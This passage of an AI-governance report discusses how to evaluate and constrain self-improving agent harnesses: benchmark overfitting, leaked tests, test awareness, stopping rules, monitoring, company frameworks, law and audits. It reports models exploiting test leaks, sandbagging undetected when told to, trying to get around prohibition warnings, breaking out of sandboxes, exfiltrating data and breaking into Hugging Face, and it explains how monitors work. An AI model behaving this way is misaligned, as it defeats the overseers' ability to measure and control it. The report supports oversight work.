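If a team rejects every harness that fails a safety benchmark, the search will favour harnesses that pass it, including any that misbehave only in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. The benchmark is then part of the selection process, so it is no longer an independent check. If a long search produces 100 harmful candidates and the benchmark catches 95, the team can still end up with one of the other five, and running the same benchmark again won't reveal the harm.

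The usual safeguard is to hide some tests, use them only for measurement, and replace them regularly. SelfImprove-Bench generates its final tasks before the search begins and hides them from the improver. But hidden information can leak. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to judge which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. According to OpenAI, some interim versions of a model worked this out from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

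Fresh tasks also need to differ enough from the old ones. In the RRSI experiments, the unused legal tasks were too much like the old ones to show how little the unrestricted search had improved results elsewhere.

A company's own decisions are part of a larger loop. OpenAI's launch announcement reports the RSI Index under a heading about how GPT-5.6 speeds up the company's work. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained its models on these tests, but it has a reason to prefer models that do well on them. An outside group could more easily keep such a measure independent.

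### Saturated tests and missing ones

A benchmark can't show further change once every new model passes it. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents learn unfamiliar games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though OpenAI ran Astra in a harness with two changed settings. The test went from too hard to too easy within one model generation, so it would have given little warning of changes in between.

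Developers can replace a saturated test, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the original version, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On a new version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Without scores from the same models on both versions, the switch would have looked like a collapse in ability.

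Some of the original scores came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used it. But scoring may also explain part of the drop, since the original scoring gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the new results in terms of complete attacks.

Goals that nobody measures are a harder problem. Liu and colleagues warn that improvement can go in the wrong direction when the evaluation criteria differ from the real objective, and better tests of the same criteria won't fix that. OpenAI's results for Astra show how one reasonable measure can improve while another gets worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Yet its written reasoning had become harder to monitor, which OpenAI knew only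 because it had tested monitorability separately.

Averages can hide the same kind of conflict. GPT-6 Sol received fewer flags than its predecessor for minor misbehaviour overall, but more for moving data out of places where it belonged. A team that combined everything into one alignment score would have seen only the improvement. The practical response is to report many measures separately and have people look for problems that none of them covers, though no list of measures will be complete.

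### Models that recognise a test

Even a hidden, fresh and relevant test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model behaved better because of it, but a good result from such a test is weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

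More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI had models redo tasks from its own programmers' everyday work, the share of runs in which the written reasoning showed awareness of a test was much lower:

- GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.56%
- GPT-6 Sol: 4.76%
- GPT-6 Astra: 8.83%

OpenAI then removed every task on which any of the three models had shown such awareness. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 36% in the full comparison. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on cases where a model wrote that it might be in a test.

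However, a model could recognise a test without writing that down, and newer models have more control over what they write. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to think about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests and avoid detection. If a model did this unprompted, a self-improvement index would be too low when accuracy mattered most. The result shows what Astra can do when told to, since OpenAI's alignment tests found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

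### How often is often enough?

At the pace of the AIDE² run, a system would go through almost 700 rewrites in the eight weeks between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra launches. OpenAI presumably tests its models more often than it publishes results, but measuring only at each release would be too slow for a loop that edits its own harness. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, safety collapsed around round 60 of 100. With checks every 50 rounds, the collapse would have shown up only at the end of the run.

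Testing after every round can still miss a slow decline. Suppose an agent starts by refusing 99% of harmful requests and loses half a percentage point each round. With 200 test requests, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the first loss is too small to detect. A monitor that compares each version only with the one before could miss the decline entirely. Comparing each version with the original would reveal it well before round 20, when the refusal rate is down to 89%, which is a good argument for SAHOO's fixed starting point.

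Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of raising one, and the tests are independent, then over 20 rounds the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A team could require two bad results in a row before stopping, though it would then respond more slowly. It could also run a quick test every round and a thorough one whenever the quick test gives a suspicious result.

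### Does anyone act on the result?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires certain safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level in cybersecurity and biology, but not in AI self-improvement. The GPT-6 models didn't reach High in self-improvement either. The self-improvement tests have therefore not yet triggered the safeguards for a High rating.

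Cybersecurity is a better example of a measurement leading to action. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the higher "Critical" level, it tightened access to the model and extended monitoring that can alert people who can stop a job. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. So a company can act on its own tests, at least while the break-in at Hugging Face is recent.

OpenAI wrote most of those tests, set the thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. The thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI based the thresholds for some of its biology tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. METR's separate judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol was a useful check, but it relied partly on OpenAI's scores.

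A company may find it harder to act on a self-improvement score than on a cybersecurity score, because it gains little from a model that attacks other people's computers but a great deal from one that speeds up its research. OpenAI announced the 16-point rise in the RSI Index as good news. Setting a threshold before the results come in would make it harder to explain away a score that warrants a pause.

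## What limits can be set on a system that rewrites its harness?

The most important limits are the ones the system can't change. A threshold for pausing the system does little good if the system can edit its own score or keep running after the pause. A check inside the loop can reject a bad edit, but people still have to protect the evaluator, decide what the system may access or change, and decide when the loop ends.

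### What each limit prevents, and what it costs

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading scripts and run logs in read-only storage, outside the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the agent works). The improver then can't weaken the tests or invent a record of passing them. This takes almost no computing power, but people have to maintain the grading scripts, because the improver can't repair a faulty test either. It also doesn't remove loopholes already in the grading.

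Fixed permissions stop an improver from giving its agent new files, accounts or network access, but they can also greatly limit performance. For example, a ban on internet access would have ruled out the web tools that accounted for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in Evo-Bench.

Software has to enforce the system's permissions, because written instructions aren't reliable enough. OpenAI found that in 17.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a warning that prohibited an action. In a separate test, a second model reviewed risky commands and blocked the unsafe ones, and Astra never completed a prohibited action.

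Sandboxes also become less secure as models improve. OpenAI gave models 22 challenges that involved breaking through software similar to what it uses internally. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one and Astra at ten. OpenAI puts further layers of protection around such software, but a team that relies on a single layer should test it again with every new model.

Caps on rounds, time and spending limit the damage from any failure, including one that nobody predicted. AIDE² tried about 12 rewrites a day, so a cap of 12 between daily checks would have limited how much it could change before someone looked. However, a cap stops good and bad runs alike, so it will sometimes end a search just before it succeeds.

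A version history lets a team undo a bad change to the harness. In HarnessDev, the final version was often not the best, so returning to an earlier one would have helped. Each saved version has to include the agent's notes, tools and settings as well as its code. Restoring an old harness won't reverse emails the agent has already sent or payments it has already made.

Human approval takes more of people's time than any other limit. If a review takes an hour, checking all 99 of AIDE²'s proposed rewrites would take more than two working weeks, while checking only the seven it kept would take a day. The system would still have run the other 92 during testing, so the sandbox has to contain those. Nobody can properly review a harness of 17,000 lines in an hour. A team could instead require approval only for changes to chosen parts, such as code that spends money, contacts people or starts other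 agents.

### A stopping rule with numbers

A stopping rule ends a run based on its results. For example, a team might halt the loop after three rounds in a row without a held-out gain larger than the measurement error.

Suppose the team tests each version on 400 held-out tasks and the starting harness solves half of them. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 points. To be fairly sure that a gain is real, the team counts it only if it exceeds twice that, or 7 points. It compares each version with the last one whose gain counted, so that small gains can add up.

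| Round | Held-out score (%) | Gain since the last version that counted | Rounds in a row without a counted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | | |
| 1 | 58.5 | +8.5 (counts) | 0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | +2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 63.0 | +4.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 66.0 | +7.5 (counts) | 0 |
| 5 | 67.0 | +1.0 | 1 |
| 6 | 65.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 68.0 | +2.0 | 3 (stop) |

The loop stops after round 7, and the team returns to the version from round 4. The last version scored two points higher than that one, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The team then tests the chosen version on fresh tasks.

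If a harness has stopped improving, any one comparison will exceed the 7-point threshold by luck only about 2% of the time. But the rule will also often end a loop that is improving slowly, because one that truly gains 2 points a round will be only about 6 points up after three rounds. Using 1,600 tasks would lower the threshold to 3.5 points and usually let that loop continue, but it would require four times as much testing. A three-round rule would also have ended the Terminal-Bench search by Lee and colleagues long before its best harness appeared in round seven.

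This rule saves money but does little for safety, because it stops a loop only when the system has stopped improving, so runaway improvement would never trigger it. To catch runaway improvement, a team needs a rule triggered by gains, such as pausing for a new safety assessment whenever the score has risen 15 points since the last one. In the example, that would pause the loop after round 4.

### Stopping when something looks wrong

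Scores can rise while behaviour gets worse, so a team also needs to watch what the agent does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

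Pausing by default is sensible because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before stopping the agent. But OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could have up to an hour before anyone stops it. That delay is short enough to catch a harness that changes every two hours, but too long to stop an agent from sending out stolen data.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

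### How the companies define dangerous self-improvement

The three leading developers have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still at version 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The Google DeepMind thresholds and internal-use rule below come from version 3.0, published in September 2025.

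| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | AI substantially speeds up AI progress |
| Full automation | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI could replace all research staff at a competitive cost | AI could replace any team of AI researchers at a similar cost |
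| What prompts a new assessment | A new frontier model, a major new agent or a significant change in deployment | Regular Risk Reports, with updates on individual models in between | The end of a post-training run |
| Agents used only inside the company | Covered if they substantially advance the frontier | Covered | Covered for large deployments of models that reach these thresholds |

Meeting either of Anthropic's two conditions crosses the threshold. "Doubling" means making two years of normal progress in one year, where "normal" is the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

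METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold but far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. For its threshold to be met, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling. This condition is fairly easy to satisfy, and it could hold even if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The decision still requires judgement. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that an earlier version of this threshold had been crossed was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

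OpenAI requires tighter security at its first threshold, High. At the second, Critical, it requires a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines those safeguards or what would count as a superhuman researcher.

OpenAI's rule has already been tested in cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, but it did not announce that it would revise the framework until 11 days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and released Astra in September. A Critical rating can therefore lead to a delay and stronger safeguards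 without ending development.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it can't put adequate protections in place in time, as it did in the first version of the policy. The company now argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace. It keeps the option to pause, but relies mainly on plans for better security, alignment tests and published Risk Reports. One plan is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. Such logs could show changes to a harness, which aren't recorded in the model's weights.

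### Does a new harness prompt a new assessment?

OpenAI's framework can cover a harness change even if the model stays the same. It applies to any agent that substantially advances the frontier, and to significant new features that make an existing safety report outdated. The company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

In September, OpenAI launched Astra in a new harness called dots, which runs agents continuously and lets them start work on their own. It then repeated many of its alignment tests. Severe misbehaviour was similarly rare in dots and in Codex. But when OpenAI gave dots a chain of related tasks, increasing the number of tasks in the middle from five to ten raised the share of runs flagged for moderate overreach from 8.6% to 19.7%. Moderate overreach includes carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

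OpenAI carried over Astra's biology and cybersecurity ratings without new capability tests, and its report on dots includes no self-improvement test. So the company noticed the new harness but mainly checked the agent's behavior rather than any new capabilities. Dots was also a named product engineers had planned, whereas a harness that rewrites itself may make hundreds of small changes, none large enough to count as significant. Comparing the current harness with the last one assessed would catch this build-up, for the same reason that drift measures need a fixed starting point.

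It is less clear what Anthropic would do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that Anthropic's policy calls for reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of improvements made after training. Those triggers probably belong to an older version, since Anthropic completely rewrote the policy around Risk Reports in February 2026. One threshold in the new version concerns AI systems with enough access inside a company to influence how it trains their successors. A harness change could give an agent that access without any training.

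### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws apply to harness changes mostly through those frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers also have to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they define "substantially modified" themselves, so a new harness around the same weights may not count. The act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer.

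The EU's rules come closer to addressing harness changes explicitly. The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its voluntary code of practice calls for an updated safety report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools. However, the act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a model used only inside a company can fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

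In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices meet the California and EU rules. It lists loss of control as a risk category. None of these laws clearly requires a new assessment each time an internal agent gains a tool.

### Auditing the harness as well as the model

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track changes to the harness as well as to the model. Auditors would mainly need to check whether the harness is extending itself. A loop that writes new tools and keeps them deserves more attention than one that only retries tasks, because its reachable set may be growing.

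An auditor first needs a full list of what the harness contains. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps such a list in versioned files that cover the agent's tools and software environment, among other things. But the files describe the setup at the start of a test and don't record whether the agent extended its abilities during the test.

The audit would raise many false alarms, since most new tools don't lead to lasting improvement. Suppose a company makes 1,000 harness changes a year, ten of which add a dangerous ability. If a quick audit flags nine of those ten and 10% of the harmless changes, it will raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. The company could spend an afternoon testing after each alarm, but it couldn't run a full safety assessment every time. It would do better to save full assessments for changes that fail a second, more careful test, or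 for when many small changes have added up.

A stronger objection is that companies already test their models in good harnesses. OpenAI's framework calls for the best ones available, and Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the systems that people will build around a model. If the test harness is as good as anything the model could write later, rewriting it adds little risk. Singularity-Bench partly supports this view, since its best model-written harness only roughly matched Claude Code. But in the ARC-AGI-3 games, adapting a well-engineered harness to each game brought large gains. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities, partly because harnesses keep improving.

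Testing an agent's abilities in advance also can't show how later edits will affect its behaviour. The agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had saved lessons from fixing bugs. An audit that looked only for new tools would miss this change. To catch it, an audit would have to repeat the behaviour tests whenever the agent's memory, instructions or approval steps changed.

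The case for auditing behaviour is therefore stronger than the case for auditing ability. Nobody has shown that a harness audit catches dangerous abilities that good model tests miss. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that checking the model alone would be enough for richer harnesses that don't let a fixed model solve new tasks, but they haven't tested whether such harnesses do. Recording every change takes so little effort that it is justified without waiting for the result.

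### Giving outsiders access

A company that audits its own harnesses has an interest in the result. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. METR has since assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research. For Astra, however, OpenAI again reported outside capability test results for biology and cybersecurity but only its own for self-improvement.

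Both companies have recently given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

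OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Inside access is very important for evaluating a harness that keeps changing. An outsider who tests only the released product sees one version, and can't tell whether an earlier version removed an approval step that a later one restored. An evaluator inside the company could find the removal in the change history, if the company keeps one and the agreed scope of the evaluation includes its internal agents.
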